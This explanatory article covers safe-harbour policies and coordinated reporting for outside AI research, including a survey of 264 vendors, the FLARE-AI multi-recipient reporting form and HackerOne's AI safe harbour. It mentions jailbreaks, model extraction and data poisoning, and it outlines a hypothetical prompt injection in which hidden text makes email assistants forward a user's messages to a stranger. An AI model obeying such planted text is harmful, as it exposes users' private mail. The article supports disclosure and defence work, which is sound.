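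Existing safe harbours mostly covered conventional security research. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher was acting in good faith. This weakens the protection, because a company embarrassed by a finding could decide that the researcher had acted in bad faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities after seeing a draft of the proposal, but the exact scope remained ambiguous.

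Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre took the idea to US policymakers in June 2024 with *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. Eight months later, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection for outside testing (*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025).

### What 264 vendors put in writing

Piao and colleagues found that these promises are rare among AI vendors more widely. They took vendors from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm, and looked for policies in the standard security files on vendors' websites, on bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 documents, and no reporting channel at the other 96 vendors. Two researchers independently classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement).

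A safe harbour clause appeared in 67% of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws and in 18% of the other 120. Together, these came from roughly 54 vendors, or one in five of the whole sample. The clauses may not protect someone who tests a model's behaviour, because a vendor can make protection conditional on following the programme's rules, and eight of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them. Vendors included other attacks on models much more often. Model extraction, which means copying a confidential model by querying it, was in scope in nine of ten mentions, poisoned training data in six of seven, and adversarial examples in four of five.

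The largest group, 115 vendors, had a reporting channel but no stated position on AI flaws. Researchers who find flaws in these vendors' products have to guess whether a report is welcome and whether their testing was allowed. Piao and colleagues also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to AI-related policy between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product. At least twenty vendors made changes in 2024, so the counts may already be out of date.

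### One flaw in three companies' models

A researcher with full legal protection still has to work out where to report a flaw. The 2022 workshop found that companies had no trusted forum for sharing news of attacks on their AI systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), from a group led by Shayne Longpre, called for standardised reports, legal protections and a way to relay reports along the supply chain. Longpre and colleagues then built FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to many organisations.

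The designers of the FLARE-AI reporting form first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The designers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive the reports wanted details such as the exact model version and whether the finder had used an app or a programming interface. FLARE-AI requires six fields and offers up to 30, depending on earlier answers.

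Suppose a researcher discovers hidden text that makes email assistants from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI forward a user's messages to a stranger. On the FLARE-AI form, the researcher first answers that the flaw hasn't yet caused harm, that someone with bad intentions could use it, and that it doesn't involve child sexual abuse material. The form then shows the questions for a vulnerability. The researcher selects the affected models, describes the attack and how to repeat it, and says when they plan to publish. The form shows each company's relevant policies and suggests recipients, which would include the three developers and probably the coordination centre CERT/CC. The researcher can remove any recipient, or download the report and send it privately. FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

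The separate forms of the three companies and CERT/CC have 30 or 31 required fields in total. Shared reporting saves a modest amount of time, but its greater benefit may be that the researcher doesn't need to know CERT/CC exists. Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't even know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

FLARE-AI can notify the right companies only if the researcher knows which models are affected. Attacks that worked on Claude in Gray Swan's follow-up contest often worked on other models too, but a researcher who had tried only Claude might not think to select the others. Non-disclosure terms, such as those of Anthropic's biology bounty, are another obstacle to shared reporting.

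There is still little evidence that FLARE-AI works. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team fixed. The team had not measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### A faulty part and a shared habit

A weakness shared by several companies' AI models resembles a faulty part sold to several car makers. After the Jeep attack, the US road-safety regulator asked whether the radio's manufacturer had supplied similar units for other vehicles. The manufacturer would have had a list of customers, and a single software fix might have worked for most of them.

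The three email assistants have no such supplier. Their developers trained the models separately, but the models respond to the same text in the same way. Each company has to reproduce the attack and find its own fix, which could take one company a week and another three months. If the first company to finish publishes immediately, it exposes the others' customers. FLARE-AI collects the researcher's publication plans, but the companies or a coordinator still have to agree on a date.

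The car comparison fits better when many products run on one developer's model, because the model is then a shared part that its developer can change for everyone. But outsiders may not know which model a product uses. Piao and colleagues recommend that sellers of such products either pass reports on to the model's developer or state which model they use and where to report its flaws.

When a company forwards a researcher's report to another company, it can create a new legal risk for the researcher, because one company's promise not to sue doesn't bind another. Tesla reserves the right to forward reports of flaws in other vendors' products without further discussion with the researcher. GitHub tells the researcher first and requires the other company to promise not to take legal action. It shares the researcher's name only with written permission. GitHub's rule is better for researchers,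 and AI companies could adopt it without waiting for a common reporting system.

### What exists in late 2026

| Who | What they have adopted | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| US copyright officials | An exemption for good-faith security research, renewed in 2024 | They refused one for research on AI behaviour |
| US Justice Department | A 2022 policy of not charging good-faith security research under the CFAA | A policy, not a law, and written for security research |
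| OpenAI | A safe harbour that includes some research on models | Uncertain scope when introduced |
| HackerOne | A standard safe harbour for AI research | Each organisation has to choose it |

The HackerOne text is the most promising of these because many companies can adopt the same wording. CyberScoop describes it as an attempt to offer AI researchers protection similar to the Justice Department's. According to HackerOne (2026), which launched it in January, organisations that adopt it agree to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, to support researchers if a third party makes a claim, and not to sue over good-faith AI research.

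HackerOne also advises organisations not to decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and not to withdraw protection afterwards, which addresses the "sole discretion" problem. But companies have to opt in to the AI safe harbour, while HackerOne turns on its older one for conventional security research by default in new programmes. The AI version covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a business that builds on someone else's model can't authorise attacks on that model. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch.

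HackerOne's announced promises don't explicitly include keeping accounts open, although an exemption from the terms of service might have that effect. Some private bounties solve the problem for the people they accept. Anthropic, for example, gives its testers a separate copy of the model to attack.

The EU's AI Act provides for incident reporting on high-risk systems. This should help regulators learn about failures, but it is separate from protecting outsiders who find them. FLARE-AI doesn't yet produce reports in the format any particular regulator requires.

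### Attackers who claim to be researchers

Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbour wouldn't protect malicious users, because it would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to commit fraud would have broken the rules and could still be sued. Safe harbour also wouldn't prevent criminal prosecution.

This answers the objection to the legal promise better than it answers the objection to the technical promise. A court can take a year to examine someone's conduct, but a company has to decide quickly whether to close an account. Account bans are also part of the defence, as OpenAI argued after AISI tested its biological safeguards, and a rule that slowed bans would weaken it.

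With an appeals process, the company would decide who is a genuine researcher after banning accounts rather than before. Suppose it suspends 1,000 accounts, 50 of which belong to researchers, and 200 attackers also appeal by posing as researchers. If reviewers approve 90% of the genuine appeals and 5% of the false ones, 45 researchers and 10 attackers get their accounts back. The company can keep its classifiers on for all of them, so the attackers regain only a guarded model, which they could probably have reached with a new account anyway. For biological weapons, even ten attackers may be too many, so it makes sense to require approval in advance. For most other subjects, restoring the researchers' access looks worth letting those few attackers back in.

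Having universities approve researchers would let fewer attackers in, but independent researchers have nobody to vouch for them. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that companies would choose only friendly institutions as partners.

### Sending dangerous methods to more people

Wider reporting gives more people access to working attacks. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five recipients and 26% with 30. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports, partly because its team recognises that a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Its design also allows developers to receive the full technical details while incident databases receive only what is safe to publish. For the email attack, only three companies and a coordinator would receive the hidden text.

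Secrecy is also risky, because an attacker may discover the same method and use it against a company nobody warned. A developer doesn't always need the exact prompt to start working on a fix. For the most dangerous subjects, a description of the type of attack, or an offer to run it privately against the developer's model, might be enough.

Some evidence, such as child abuse images, is illegal to possess. Child safety organisations told Longpre and colleagues that a reporting form could end up distributing these images, and only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on this. FLARE-AI stops reports that involve such images and directs the person to specialist authorities.

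### Who pays for the checking

Shared reporting could also worsen the flood of AI-written reports. If checking a report takes an hour, an invented flaw sent to 20 companies through one form wastes 20 hours. The FLARE-AI team finished consulting its experts in August 2025, before several bounties closed or cut their rewards because of AI-written reports. Security researchers had already warned the team about near-identical reports and suggested software that compares their meaning rather than their exact wording. Small developers may also lack the staff to connect their systems to FLARE-AI.

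A coordinator that reproduced each attack before forwarding it would cut the 20 hours to one hour. It would need accounts with every major developer, protection from having them suspended, and people who could judge the results. The staff time saved would give the companies good reason to fund it jointly, provided that none of them could decide which reports it sent to the others.
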